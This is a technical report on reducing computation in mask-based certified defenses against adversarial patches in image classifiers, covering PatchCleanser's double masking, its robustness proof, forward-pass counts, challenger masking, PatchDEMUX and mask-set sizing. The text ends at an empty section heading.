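# Reducing the number of forward passes in mask-based certified defenses against adversarial patches

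## What the defense must guarantee and what it costs

An adversarial patch is a small region of an image that an attacker alters to make a classifier give the wrong label. The attacker chooses where the patch goes and can set its pixels to any values. Mask-based defenses classify the image many times, each time with a different region blanked out, so that at least one copy contains no part of the patch. They then derive the final label from all the predictions. For some images, the designers of such a defense can prove that no patch of a given size would change that label. The defense requires a lot of computation because each masked copy needs its own forward pass, which is one run of the network on one input.

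### The attack and the usual test setting

Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) introduced the attack in *Adversarial Patch* with a printed sticker. VGG16, an image classifier, labelled their photograph of a tabletop "banana" with 97% confidence, but "toaster" with 99% confidence after they put the sticker on the table. They had optimised the sticker over many images, positions, rotations and sizes, so an attacker could print it and use it in a scene nobody had photographed beforehand. They pointed out that an attacker who tailors the patch to one known image can use far fewer pixels. A defense has to hold against that attacker too.

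Many defenses try to find and remove the patch, or repaint the image with a generative model. These defenses have no proof of robustness, and an attacker who knows the method can design a patch to evade it (an adaptive attack). *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) tested defenses for object detectors and found that adaptive attacks substantially bypass existing ones. Among the methods that detect or segment the patch, only PAD was largely unaffected. Object detection is a different task from classification, but in both, success against known attacks does not guarantee robustness to new ones.

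A proof needs a fixed statement of what the attacker may do, called a threat model. The usual one allows a single square patch, at any position and with any content. The attacker also knows the whole defense, including the network's weights and the position of every mask. *PatchCURE* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2023), a defense that reuses the early layers of the network, sets the patch at 32 × 32 pixels in a 224 × 224 image, or about 2% of the area. Its images come from ImageNet, a benchmark with 1,000 classes. Later papers use similar sizes. *CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tests squares of 1%, 2% and 3% on ImageNet, and *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (Saxena, Verma and colleagues, 2026) uses 2.4%.

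In symbols, write r for an array the size of the image, with zeros inside the patch and ones everywhere else. From a clean image x the attacker can make any image in the set

A(x) = { r ⊙ x + (1 − r) ⊙ x′ },

where ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel, x′ is any image at all, and r ranges over every allowed position. In their conference slides Xiang, Wu and colleagues count how large this set is. A 32 × 32 patch has 193 × 193 = 37,249 possible positions. Its 1,024 pixels, with three colour values of eight bits each, allow 2^24,576 different contents, a number of about 7,400 digits. Nobody can test a defense on all of them, so the guarantee has to come from an argument that covers the whole set at once.

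The threat model also assumes that the attacker changes no pixels outside the patch and that the defender has a conservative estimate of the patch's size. A guarantee for one 32 × 32 square also covers any smaller patch that fits inside such a square, but not a 40 × 40 square or two stickers at opposite corners. *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021), the mask-based defense that most of the later work builds on, treats other shapes and multiple patches as stronger attackers and analyses them separately.

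### Certificates and the three measures

A certificate is a proof about one image. For a clean image x with true label y, and a defended classifier D, it establishes that D(x′) = y for every x′ in A(x). Three measures follow, and the literature reports most defenses by them:

- Clean accuracy is the share of unattacked test images that the defended model labels correctly.
- Certified accuracy is the share of test images for which the certificate holds.
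- Throughput is the number of images the system labels per second on stated hardware.

Certified accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy, because A(x) contains x itself (the attacker may leave the image unchanged). An undefended network has a certified accuracy of zero in these comparisons, however high its clean accuracy.

Certified accuracy is a lower bound on accuracy under attack. Xiang and colleagues report 62.1% for PatchCleanser on ImageNet against a 2% square patch. This means the defended model labels at least 62.1% of the test images correctly, no matter what patch of that size an attacker places on them. A new attack using such a patch cannot lower the figure, because every image it produces is in A(x), and the proof covers all of A(x). A larger patch, a retrained network or a different set of images requires a new calculation.

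Accuracy under a particular attack is an upper bound on worst-case accuracy, because a better attack may lower it further. Saxena and colleagues report both this figure and certified accuracy, which is a lower bound, for a defended ResNet-50, a common convolutional network, on 2,000 images of traffic signs. Its certified accuracy was 60.0%, and it labelled 85.7% of the images correctly under attack by patches optimised separately for each image. The attack was a weak test of the defense because they optimised the patches against the undefended model. The worst-case accuracy on these images lies between the two figures. Part of the gap may be weakness that a stronger attack would expose. Part may arise because the check behind the certificate is sufficient but not necessary for robustness, so an image that fails it may still be robust.

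Published definitions differ, which matters when comparing figures. *CrossCert* (2024) counts an image as certifiably recoverable if every patched version receives the same label as the clean one, even if that label is wrong. Certified accuracy, as defined above, also requires that label to be correct, so its percentage is lower or equal for the same defense.

### Inference and certification

A certified defense consists of two procedures, inference and certification. Inference runs in deployment on every incoming image, taking an image of unknown label and returning a label. Certification takes a clean image with its true label and returns yes or no. It runs beforehand on a labelled test set, so it adds no computation in deployment. *PatchDEMUX* (2025), a defense for classifiers that give several labels to one image, also separates the two procedures and uses certification only for evaluation.

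Certification and inference can require very different numbers of forward passes. Saxena and colleagues used 36 masks and PatchCleanser's double-masking procedure, which hides regions one mask at a time and then, where the answers disagree, two at a time. To certify an image, they needed the correct label under all 666 combinations of two masks (counting a mask paired with itself). Inference stops after 36 passes if all the one-mask answers agree, and needs at most 666. Evaluating just 2,000 of the 12,630 available test images took 1.33 million passes per model. That is a lot of computation for a researcher, but it is a poor guide to how fast the defense would run in a car. The 36 passes that suffice for an easy clean image are usually too few under attack, because a working patch tends to cause the disagreement that triggers the second round.

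Certification also cannot simply be run at deployment, because the true label of a live image is unknown. *MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) proved that using the undefended model's prediction in place of the label fails on the images where certification matters most, those where a patch has changed that prediction. Suppose a clean image passes the check, and a patch then changes the undefended model's prediction. Some mask covers the patch completely. With that mask applied, the patched image is identical to the masked clean image, so the model predicts the original label. This differs from its prediction on the unmasked patched image, so the check fails. The defense may well have returned the right label, but it cannot certify that label.

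MRCert closes this gap by applying up to four masks at once, which multiplies the number of mask combinations. Zhou and colleagues report 35.1% certified accuracy on adversarially patched ImageNet inputs with 16-pixel patches, where PatchCURE certifies none. For the ordinary two-mask defense, certified accuracy is still measured on a test set, so it estimates how robust the deployed system will be on similar images but guarantees nothing about any individual image.

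### Recovery and detection

Everything so far concerns recovery, where the defense always returns a label and that label is correct on certified images. A detection defense may raise an alarm instead of returning a label, and its certificate guarantees only that a patch cannot cause a wrong label without triggering the alarm. The simplest masking detector compares the predictions under all the single masks. If they agree, it returns the common label; otherwise it raises the alarm. If all the predictions on a clean image match the true label, no patch can cause an undetected error, because the mask that hides the patch still yields the true label and any other prediction breaks the agreement.

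Detection therefore needs only single masks for its proof, and its certified accuracy is higher. In the PatchCURE experiments, a detector of this type, Minority Reports, had a certified accuracy of 74.3%, against 61.1% for PatchCleanser with the same patch size. These two figures are not directly comparable because they measure different guarantees. Minority Reports' clean accuracy was also 74.3%, well below PatchCleanser's 82.5%, because a false alarm on a clean image counts as a failure. In the PatchCleanser paper, Xiang and colleagues note a practical weakness of detection, which is that an attacker can trigger the alarm repeatedly and so disable a system with no human to take over, such as a fully driverless car.

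Agreement on a live image does not prove safety either. *PatchCensor* (2021), itself a detection method, describes how an attack can go undetected. If the network already mislabels the copy in which the mask hides the patch, the attacker can push the other copies towards the same wrong label, and the detector reports agreement. One can estimate how often this might happen from errors on clean data, but cannot rule it out for a given image.

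### Tokens, attention and receptive fields

Most ways to reduce the computation masking requires depend on how the network processes an image. Many current experiments use a vision transformer, which handles an image as a sequence of squares. Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, cut the image into squares of 16 × 16 pixels, turned each square into a vector with a learned linear map, and added a second vector for its position. The resulting vectors are called tokens. (Their paper calls the squares "patches"; in this report, "patch" always means the attacker's patch.) A 224 × 224 image gives 14 × 14 = 196 tokens, plus one extra token, whose final value the network uses to compute the class. The standard medium-sized version, ViT-B, has 12 layers and 86 million parameters. A 32 × 32 adversarial patch touches four tokens if it lines up with the grid and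 up to nine otherwise, so at the input it affects only a small part of the sequence.

In each layer, attention computes a weight for every pair of tokens from their current contents and updates each token with a weighted mixture of the others. Dosovitskiy and colleagues describe these layers as global, in contrast to convolutions, which combine only neighbouring positions. The slides by Xiang and colleagues illustrate that one corrupted token can therefore affect every token in the next layer, after which masking the original position no longer removes the attack.

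The receptive field of an internal feature is the part of the input image that can influence it. In a convolutional network with 3 × 3 filters that move one pixel at a time, a feature in the first layer depends on 3 × 3 pixels, one in the second layer depends on 5 × 5, and the field keeps growing with depth. In an ordinary vision transformer, the receptive field spans the whole image after one attention layer. Small receptive fields limit how many features a patch can corrupt, which permits defenses that run the network only once. They also limit how much information about the image each feature can carry. PatchGuard, an early defense built on small receptive fields, reached 54.6% clean accuracy on ImageNet according to Xiang and colleagues, while standard networks exceed 80%.

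### The price of masking

Masking the input image avoids that loss of accuracy but requires much more computation. In measurements published at USENIX Security 2024, Xiang and colleagues found that an undefended ViT-B processed 191.7 images per second, while PatchCleanser, in its most robust setting on the same architecture, processed 2.1. Both ran on one NVIDIA RTX A4000, a workstation graphics card, with clean images in batches of four. PatchCURE was no faster in its most robust setting, at 2.0 images per second. PatchCleanser lowered clean accuracy only slightly, from 83.7% to 82.5%, and raised certified accuracy from zero to 61.1%.

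Processing video from a 30-frame-per-second camera would need about fourteen such cards with the defended model, whereas one card could handle six such cameras with the undefended model. The slowdown depends somewhat on the measure. Throughput fell by a factor of about 91. The time to answer a single image rose from 7.5 to 460.6 milliseconds, a factor of about 61, and the estimated arithmetic per image rose from 17.6 to 1,205 billion operations, equivalent to about 68 passes of the undefended model.

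## How double masking works and how many passes it takes

The model usually gives the right label for a copy in which a mask hides the whole patch. But the defender does not know which copy that is, and the attacker can influence the labels of the others. Most masks leave the patch in view, so a simple majority vote would not help. PatchCleanser's double masking uses a second round of masking to decide which label to trust.

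### The algorithm

Each mask m is an array the size of the image, with zeros in the region it hides and ones elsewhere, so x ⊙ m is the image x with that region blanked out. A covering mask set contains N such masks. By default, Xiang and colleagues use N = 36 masks for ImageNet, arranged in a 6 × 6 grid. Each mask hides a 64 × 64 pixel region, which is larger than the 32 × 32 patch, so 36 masks can cover all 37,249 patch positions. Given an image that may contain a patch, the algorithm works as follows.

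1. Apply each of the N masks on its own and record the N labels. The most frequent one is the majority label. A mask that gives any other label is a disagreeing mask.
2. If there are no disagreeing masks, return the label they all share.
3. Otherwise, take the disagreeing masks one at a time. Keep that mask on the image, add each of the N masks in turn as a second mask, and record the N two-mask labels. If they are all the same, return that label. If not, discard the disagreeing mask and try the next one.
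4. If no disagreeing mask passes this test, return the majority label.

In step 3, the second masks include the disagreeing mask itself. Applying that mask twice hides the same region as applying it once, so it gives the same label. The two-mask labels can therefore be unanimous only if they all match the disagreeing mask's own label.

Suppose a photograph shows a bus, the set has just four masks, A to D, and the patch lies under mask B. The one-mask labels are "truck" for A, "bus" for B, "truck" for C and "van" for D. The majority label is "truck", and B and D are the disagreeing masks. The second round might give these labels:

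| Disagreeing mask | With A | With B | With C | With D | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D ("van") | truck | bus | truck | van | discard D |
| B ("bus") | bus | bus | bus | bus | return "bus" |

Mask D leaves the patch visible, so adding mask B covers the patch and changes the label. Mask B already covers the patch on its own, so a second mask only hides a little more of an ordinary photograph of a bus.

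If the patch had fooled the model only under mask D, the one-mask labels would have been "bus" three times and "van" once. Mask D would again have failed the second round, and the algorithm would have returned the majority label, "bus", which in this case is correct.

The method can go wrong when the model does not recognise the bus under two masks. Suppose B and C together hide so much of it that the model answers "van". Mask B then fails the second round as well, and the algorithm returns "truck".

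### Why certified images always get the right label

A condition called two-mask correctness rules out this failure. A clean image x with true label y satisfies it if

F(x ⊙ m ⊙ m′) = y for all masks m and m′ in the set,

where F is the undefended model. The two masks may be the same one, so the condition also requires the correct label under every single mask. Xiang and colleagues prove that double masking then returns y for every attacked version x′ of the image.

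Let m* be a mask that covers the patch. The attacked image differs from x only inside the patch, and m* blanks out all of those pixels, so x′ ⊙ m* = x ⊙ m*. Adding any other mask m to both sides gives x′ ⊙ m* ⊙ m = x ⊙ m* ⊙ m. By two-mask correctness, the model therefore answers y whenever m* is on the image, alone or with one other mask, and the content of the patch makes no difference. The algorithm can return a label at three points:

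- Agreement in the first round. One of the agreeing labels comes from m*, and that label is y. The shared label is therefore y.
- Agreement in the second round. Whichever disagreeing mask the algorithm is testing, m* is one of the second masks, and that pair gives y. If all the two-mask labels agree, they are all y. A mask with a wrong label can never pass.
- The majority label. Suppose it were wrong. Then m*, whose label is y, would be a disagreeing mask. Every pair containing m* gives y, so m* would have passed the second round and the algorithm would already have returned y. If the algorithm gets as far as the majority label, that label must be y.

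The proof does not depend on the network's architecture or training. It also holds for any choice of default label from the first round, but choosing the most frequent one keeps the number of disagreeing masks low, which reduces the number of forward passes.

The certification argument uses only the mask pairs that contain m*, the mask that covers the patch. *PatchDEMUX* therefore certifies mask positions individually. If the model labels the clean image correctly under one mask combined with every mask in the set, no patch that fits under that mask can change the prediction, even if other pairs fail.

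An image without two-mask correctness has no certificate, and an attacker may well be able to exploit that. In the notes published with their code, Xiang and colleagues outline a possible attack. The attacker finds a pair of masks that produces a wrong label, places the patch under one of them, and optimises the patch's content until most of the one-mask labels are wrong. The mask that hides the patch then fails the second round, and the algorithm returns the wrong majority label. They expect this to be fairly easy but provide no code for it.

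In their own test, Xiang and colleagues used a weaker attack, which optimised patches against the undefended model. They certified 63.6% of 1,000 ImageNet images. The defended model labelled 77.2% correctly when the attack ran for 100 steps at one random location per image, and 69.9% when it ran for 200 steps and tried ten locations. The extra steps and locations closed more than half of the gap to the certified figure.

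Double masking can reduce accuracy under attack if the underlying model is inaccurate on masked images. Saxena and colleagues found this on traffic signs with a normally trained ResNet-50, which labelled 76.6% of the attacked images correctly without the defense and 74.6% with it. A mask can hide the small symbol at the centre of a sign, which leaves the model with little information to identify the sign.

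### Counting the passes

The first round takes N passes. Each disagreeing mask that the algorithm tests takes another N, so an image with D disagreeing masks takes at most N + D × N passes. With 36 masks, an image takes 36 passes if all the masks agree, at most 72 if one disagrees, and at most 108 if two disagree. At least one mask must give the majority label, so D is at most N − 1 and the worst case is N + (N − 1) × N = N² passes, or 1,296 with 36 masks.

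That extreme would require a different label under every mask. If only two labels occur in the first round, at most half of the masks can disagree with the majority, so the maximum falls to 684. Xiang and colleagues describe the usual number of forward passes on clean images as proportional to N, because few masks disagree, and the worst case as proportional to N².

Certification has to check two-mask correctness, which covers N² = 1,296 ordered pairs of masks. The order of the masks doesn't change the masked image, since m ⊙ m′ = m′ ⊙ m, so only N(N + 1)/2 = 666 pairs need checking. Of these, 630 pair two different masks and 36 pair a mask with itself.

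For a square grid with a masks per axis, N = a², so the number of ordered pairs is a⁴:

| Masks per axis (a) | Masks (N), and passes if all agree | Ordered pairs (N²) | Unordered pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 16 | 10 |
| 3 | 9 | 81 | 45 |
| 4 | 16 | 256 | 136 |
| 5 | 25 | 625 | 325 |
| 6 | 36 | 1,296 | 666 |
| 12 | 144 | 20,736 | 10,440 |

Doubling the number of masks per axis quadruples the first-round passes and multiplies the ordered mask pairs by sixteen. Using fewer masks therefore saves many passes, but each mask must then be larger, which makes the image harder to recognise.

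Stronger attackers increase these numbers. To defend against every rectangle covering at most 1% of a 224 × 224 image, including long thin strips, Xiang and colleagues combine masks designed for six different shapes. Two of the shapes span the whole image in one direction, so their masks need to move only in the other. With six masks per axis, this would come to 156 masks and 12,246 unordered pairs. On 500 ImageNet images, certified accuracy was 49.8% against all these rectangles, compared with 68.2% against a 1% square.

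Defending against two patches takes even more passes. Only a combination of two masks is certain to hide both patches, so the first round must try every such combination, and certification must check combinations of up to four masks. Zhou and colleagues also find that recovery requires four masks. With 36 masks, a clean image would need 666 passes instead of 36, and certification would need 66,711 instead of 666. In the PatchCleanser experiments, certified accuracy was 45.8% against two 1% squares, compared with 63.2% against one 2% square.

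### Clean images and attacked images

A clean image that passes certification always stops after the first round, because the model predicts the true label under each mask applied alone. Certified accuracy is therefore a lower bound on the share of clean images that need only N passes.

The Minority Reports detector's certified accuracy of 74.3% gives a better estimate of the share of clean images that enter the second round. Xiang and colleagues ran the detector with PatchCleanser's masks, and in its strictest setting it certifies exactly those images that receive the true label under every mask. The share entering the second round is therefore at most about a quarter.

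Those images can take many extra passes. PatchCleanser on ViT-B takes an estimated average of about 68 passes per clean image, 32 more than the first round requires. If a quarter of the images account for all the extra passes, each of them needs about 128 extra on average, or about 164 in total, which corresponds to three or four disagreeing masks. An engineer who needs a steady response time should look at the distribution of run times as well as the average, even if nobody attacks the system.

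Second rounds are common under attack. On a certified image, a patch triggers the second round if it causes a wrong label under even one mask, but it cannot change the final answer.

The number of masks that disagree depends on the patch. The notes by Xiang and colleagues suggest that masks that do not remove the patch usually all lead to the same wrong label. In that case, the disagreeing masks are among those that overlap the patch. In the default grid, a 32 × 32 patch overlaps at most nine of the 36 masks in nearly every position, so the defense would need between 72 and 360 passes under such an attack.

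An attacker who wants to slow the system down could instead optimise the patch to produce many different labels under different masks. The only limit on this is double masking's worst case of 1,296 passes. Xiang and colleagues report 672.4 milliseconds per image for a vision transformer with 36 masks, compared with 16.7 milliseconds for the undefended model. Their published timing script runs on clean images, one at a time, so 672.4 milliseconds is an average for clean images, and an attacked image could take longer. At 16.7 milliseconds per pass, 1,296 passes would take almost 22 seconds. They did not test how close an attacker can get to that, but five disagreeing masks are enough to require up to 216 passes.

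Limiting the number of passes would invalidate the proof. If the system stops after a fixed number of passes and returns the majority label, it may not yet have tested the mask that hides the patch, so the label can be wrong even on a certified image.

### Savings that leave the guarantee intact

Some of these passes are redundant, and skipping them changes neither the returned label nor the certificate. The easiest way to reduce them is to check each unordered pair of masks only once. The certification pseudocode by Xiang and colleagues loops over all 1,296 ordered pairs. Saxena and colleagues number the masks and check only pairs (i, j) with i ≤ j, which leaves 666 pairs.

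Inference can avoid the same duplication by storing the label for each combination of masks. The first round already supplies the label for a disagreeing mask paired with itself, and two disagreeing masks share the pair they form. With D disagreeing masks, the total falls from N + D × N to

N + D × N − D(D + 1)/2.

With 36 masks, storing outputs saves one pass when one mask disagrees (71 instead of 72) and 15 when five disagree (201 instead of 216). In the worst case it cuts the total from 1,296 to 666. Storage therefore helps mainly with images that need many passes and does little for typical ones. It requires a network that always gives the same output for the same masked image. Xiang and colleagues describe their algorithms as deterministic, but note that results may differ by less than 0.1% across hardware because of rounding.

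Xiang and colleagues' procedure also stops certification at the first wrong label, because a single failed pair denies the certificate. Certified images still need all 666 checks. At 62.1% certified accuracy, the 50,000 ImageNet validation images would need at least 20.7 million forward passes, compared with 33.3 million without early stopping. The saving is useful in research, where Xiang and colleagues report three hours to two days for each of their experiments.

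The order of the checks affects how soon certification can stop. It makes sense to try the single masks first, because one failure among them shows, after at most 36 passes, that the image can't be certified. It also helps to start with masks that are likely to cause errors. For a small convolutional network with normal training, Saxena and colleagues measured an error of about 3% with a mask at the border of a traffic sign, but 50–59% with any of the four masks over the centre. Starting with pairs that include a central mask would expose most of the failures early.

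One reason not to stop early is that the full set of labels can be reused. Saxena and colleagues compute all 666 labels once per image and use them for both certification and inference, so measuring clean accuracy requires no further passes. With early stopping, only the images that fail certification need a separate inference run to measure clean accuracy, because the defense classifies every certified image correctly, with or without an attack.

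The second round of inference allows a similar shortcut. As written, the algorithm computes all N two-mask labels before it checks whether they agree. It could instead discard a disagreeing mask as soon as one two-mask label differs from that mask's own label, without changing the final answer. This reduces computation only for masks that fail, since a mask must pass all N checks before the algorithm returns its label.

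Testing the disagreeing masks against each other first would make this more effective. If two of them lead to different labels, the label predicted with both masks applied can match at most one, so a single pass eliminates at least one mask.

Xiang and colleagues also suggest spreading the masked copies over several graphics cards, or running the defense on only some frames of a video. Extra cards shorten the wait without reducing the number of passes. Skipping frames reduces the total but leaves the skipped frames unprotected.

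### An alternative with linear worst-case cost

In an appendix to the PatchCleanser paper, Xiang and colleagues describe a second inference algorithm, called challenger masking, that compares masks in pairs. It has the same first round as double masking and also returns the shared label if all the masks agree. If they do not, it continues as follows:

1. Pick one mask at random as the current candidate.
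2. Pick another mask at random from those whose label differs from the candidate's. This is the challenger.
3. Apply both masks together. If the model gives the challenger's label, remove the candidate and make the challenger the new candidate. Otherwise, remove the challenger.
4. Repeat from step 2 until all the remaining masks have the same label, and return that label.

Every comparison takes one pass and removes one mask, so there are at most N − 1 comparisons and 2N − 1 passes in total. For 36 masks that is at most 71 passes, compared with 1,296 for double masking as written, or 666 with stored labels.

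Certification checks the same condition as before, two-mask correctness on the clean image. Suppose it holds, and let m* again be a mask that covers the patch. The model predicts y with m* alone and with any pair of masks that includes m*. If m* is the candidate, the pair's label differs from the challenger's, so the algorithm removes the challenger. If m* is the challenger, the pair's label matches its own, so the algorithm removes the candidate. The algorithm therefore never removes m*, whatever the random choices, so the only label left at the end is y. Both algorithms have the same certified accuracy.

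Xiang and colleagues compared the two algorithms on clean ImageNet images and found that challenger masking was faster but had "slightly lower" accuracy. They show the difference only in a plot and give no exact figure.

Their explanation is that double masking accepts a minority label less readily. It accepts one only if the mask that produced the label still gives it when combined with every second mask. In challenger masking, one mask can eliminate another mask that would later have shown that a third mask's label was wrong.

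For example, suppose the classifier sees a clean photograph of a bus and predicts "bus" under masks A, B and C but "van" under masks D and E. With two masks applied, it predicts "van" for the pairs D–A, E–B and E–C, and "bus" for D–B and E–A.

Double masking rejects D because of its pair with B, rejects E because of its pair with A, and correctly returns "bus". Challenger masking might start with D as the candidate. D eliminates A, B eliminates D, and E eliminates B and C, so the algorithm returns "van". Testing E with A would have exposed the mistake, but A had already been eliminated. This can happen only on images without two-mask correctness, so it affects clean accuracy but not certified accuracy.

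The difference in the number of passes also depends on the image. If one mask on a clean image gives a wrong label and loses its first comparison, challenger masking finishes after 37 passes, while double masking takes 71 even when it reuses stored labels.

Challenger masking and double masking may take the same number of passes under a simple attack. Suppose only one mask hides the patch and the other 35 all give the same wrong label. Challenger masking has to compare the correct mask with each of the other 35, for a total of 71 passes. Double masking with stored labels also takes 71. Challenger masking takes fewer passes when there are many disagreeing masks, which is also the situation an attacker would create to slow the system down.

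Its comparisons have to run one after another, because each depends on the previous result. Double masking can process a set of second masks as one batch, or divide them among several graphics cards. Cutting the number of passes may therefore not shorten the response time by the same factor.

A system can also use both algorithms, choosing between them after the first round. This doesn't weaken the certificate, because each algorithm returns the true label for every attacked version of a certified image. With 36 masks and stored labels, for example, the system could run double masking when at most three masks disagree and challenger masking otherwise. No image would then take more than 138 passes, and most images with only a few disagreements would still benefit from double masking, the more cautious algorithm.

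### Reusing passes across many labels: PatchDEMUX

Storing outputs saves far more forward passes with a multi-label classifier, which gives a yes or no for each class. *PatchDEMUX* treats each class as a separate binary problem and applies a single-label defense to it. In the experiments, that defense is PatchCleanser with double masking.

A single forward pass produces predictions for every class, so PatchDEMUX saves the output for each masked image and runs the decision steps of double masking on the saved outputs, class by class. Those steps take very little time compared with a forward pass. Running the whole defense separately for each class would multiply the number of forward passes by the number of classes, which is 80 for MS-COCO, a benchmark of everyday scenes.

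The paper reports median run times per image for a vision transformer on 2,000 randomly chosen MS-COCO images, processed one at a time. To show the effect of the number of classes, the comparison includes a version of the defense that considers only the first class:

| Median time per image (ms) | 2 × 2 masks | 4 × 4 masks | 6 × 6 masks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended model | 31.1 | 31.1 | 31.1 |
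| Defense for one class | 200.6 | 675.0 | 1,451.1 |
| Defense for all 80 classes | 317.3 | 1,892.3 | 5,668.7 |
| 80 classes relative to one | 1.6 | 2.8 | 3.9 |

With 36 masks, 80 separate runs at the one-class speed would take about 116 seconds. Reusing the outputs cuts this to 5.7 seconds, which is still 182 times as long as the undefended model takes.

The defense remains slower for 80 classes than for one because the algorithm needs a second round with any mask that changes the answer for even one class, which is more likely when there are more classes. If the median one-class run stops after its 36 first-round passes, the 80-class time corresponds to roughly 140 passes, or about three masks per image that need a second round.

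For any one class, at most 18 of the 36 masked predictions can differ from the majority, because there are only two possible answers. But the masks that produce these minority predictions can vary by class, so all 36 may need a second round. If the system stores the result for each unordered pair of masks and reuses it, the total cannot exceed 666 passes, regardless of the number of classes. The second round is also easier for an attacker to trigger than with a single-label model, because a patch only has to disturb one of the 80 classes.

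*PatchDEMUX* also uses the two-mask outputs in certification. Whenever the prediction for a class is wrong under a pair of masks, it marks both masks as vulnerable for that class. By the argument above about individual mask positions, the class remains safe from any patch that fits under an unmarked mask.

The procedure can then count how many classes are vulnerable at each mask position. Because there is only one patch, the highest count limits how many classes the patch can affect at once. Suppose an image shows a dog, a bicycle and some people, and none of the three classes passes certification by itself. If "dog" and "bicycle" are vulnerable only at the bottom left and "people" only near the top, no single patch can make the model miss all three.

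In the paper, counting by position moderately improved certified average precision, from 41.8% to 44.9%, for a 2% patch and 36 masks. Average precision summarises what share of the reported objects are really present as the model reports more of them. On clean images, it was 85.3% with the defense and 91.1% without it.

This method has to identify which masks are vulnerable for each class, so it cannot stop at the first incorrect prediction. It must check all 666 mask pairs for every image, though each forward pass covers all 80 classes.

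In deployment, the number of masks has a much larger effect on speed. With 16 masks instead of 36, the defense for all 80 classes took a third of the time. In a separate test on models without special training for masks, the same reduction lowered both clean and certified average precision by at most two points.

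## Choosing how many masks to use

Using fewer masks is the simplest way to reduce the number of forward passes in double masking, but the masks then have to be larger to cover every possible position of the patch. Larger masks hide more of the object, so the model makes more mistakes and fewer images pass certification.

### Building a covering mask set

Besides the image size, the designer has to fix the patch size, which *PatchDEMUX* describes as the level of threat, and the number of masks, which it describes as the computational budget. In the PatchCleanser paper, Xiang and colleagues use both to build a mask set, working along one axis at a time. Let n be the side length of the image, p the side length of the patch and a the number of masks per axis.

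1. Compute the stride, which is the distance between the starting points of neighbouring masks: s = ⌈(n − p + 1)/a⌉, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up.
2. Compute the side of each mask: m = p + s − 1.
3. Place masks starting at pixels 0, s, 2s and so on, as long as they fit in the image. If the last of them stops short of the far edge, add one more that starts at pixel n − m and ends exactly at the edge.

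The stride follows from counting patch positions. A patch of side p can start at n − p + 1 different pixels along the axis. A mask that starts at pixel i hides patches that start at any of the s positions from i to i + m − p. The a masks can therefore cover a × s positions, and rounding up makes this at least n − p + 1.

To prove that some mask hides the patch at every position, suppose the patch starts at pixel j. Let i be the largest multiple of s that does not exceed j, so j ≤ i + s − 1. The patch ends at pixel j + p − 1, which is at most i + s + p − 2 = i + m − 1, the last pixel under a mask that starts at i. If this mask fits in the image, it belongs to the set and hides the patch. If it does not fit, then i > n − m, so the patch lies between pixel n − m and the far edge, and the last mask hides it.

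For a row of six pixels and a patch two pixels wide, a stride of 1 gives five masks of width 2. A stride of 2 gives three masks of width 3, starting at pixels 0, 2 and 3.

In two dimensions, the set contains a mask for every pair of horizontal and vertical positions. Masks at some horizontal position cover the patch's full width, and masks at some vertical position cover its full height, so the mask at both positions hides the whole patch.

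With the usual 32 × 32 patch in a 224 × 224 image, n − p + 1 is 193. Six masks per axis give s = ⌈193/6⌉ = 33 and m = 32 + 33 − 1 = 64. The masks start at pixels 0, 33, 66, 99, 132 and 160 on each axis, which makes 36 masks and 1,296 ordered pairs. Three masks per axis give s = ⌈193/3⌉ = 65 and m = 96. These masks start at pixels 0, 65 and 128, which makes nine masks and 81 ordered pairs.

The same formulas give the following sizes for other budgets:

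| Masks per axis (a) | Masks (N) | Stride (s) | Mask side (m) | Image area under one mask | Most that two masks hide |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 97 | 128 | 32.7% | 63.3% |
| 3 | 9 | 65 | 96 | 18.4% | 36.7% |
| 4 | 16 | 49 | 80 | 12.8% | 25.5% |
| 5 | 25 | 39 | 70 | 9.8% | 19.5% |
| 6 | 36 | 33 | 64 | 8.2% | 16.3% |
| 12 | 144 | 17 | 48 | 4.6% | 9.2% |

Adding masks helps less and less, because a mask can never be smaller than the patch. Going from three to six masks per axis shortens each mask's side by 32 pixels, but going from six to twelve shortens it by only 16. Each doubling quadruples the number of first-round passes.

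The formula gives the smallest size at which a² square masks can cover every patch position, however they are arranged. A mask of side m covers (m − p + 1)² of the (n − p + 1)² positions, so a² masks can cover them all only if m − p + 1 is at least (n − p + 1)/a. The formula rounds this bound up to a whole number of pixels.

### How accuracy falls as masks grow

Xiang and colleagues varied the number of masks from 4 to 36 on 5,000 randomly chosen ImageNet images, using a vision transformer and a 2% patch. As the number of masks increased, certified accuracy rose steeply at first and then levelled off, as the mask sizes in the table suggest. With 36 masks, the defense had 83.8% clean accuracy and 62.2% certified accuracy, and took 672.4 milliseconds per image. With four masks, it took 78.8 milliseconds, less than five times as long as the undefended model. Clean accuracy was still 82.7%, but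 certified accuracy dropped to 44.3%.

The two measures respond so differently because certification is much stricter. It requires the right label under every pair of masks, and with four masks a single pair can hide almost two thirds of the image. A clean image is classified correctly if all the first-round masks give the right label, or if the majority label is right and no disagreeing mask overturns it.

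More masks may also protect clean accuracy by making it harder for a wrong label to pass the second round. Xiang and colleagues suggest this to explain why the larger mask set raised clean accuracy from 84.2% to 85.4% in their test with rectangular patches, a difference of six images out of 500.

Certified accuracy depends on the number and position of the masks as well as the area they hide. Against a patch of 112 × 112 pixels, a set of 36 masks needs a mask side of 130 pixels, and Xiang and colleagues certified 20.5% of images with it. They certified more than twice as many in the setting that needs the least computation, which uses four masks of almost the same side, 128 pixels. In both sets, a pair of masks can hide a little under two thirds of the image. But the set of four has only ten pairs to check, and all its masks sit in the corners, while the set of 36 has 666 pairs and some of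 its masks cover the middle of the image, where the object usually is. A small mask set therefore loses accuracy because its masks are large, but regains some because there are fewer pairs on which certification can fail.

How much a particular application loses depends on its objects. Xiang and colleagues measured object size using ImageNet's bounding boxes and found that certified accuracy was generally higher for larger objects. The 32 × 32 patch can cover a small object completely, and so can any mask that hides the patch. Similarity between classes may also matter. They certified every test image of some classes, such as hamsters and African hunting dogs, but only 4% of images of the Appenzeller, a breed of dog. ImageNet contains several similar-looking Swiss breeds, so a mask that hides one distinguishing detail may cause a mistake. For a designer who needs to recognise only a few classes,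 comparing mask sets on their own images is more informative than an average over 1,000 classes.

### Nine masks compared with 36

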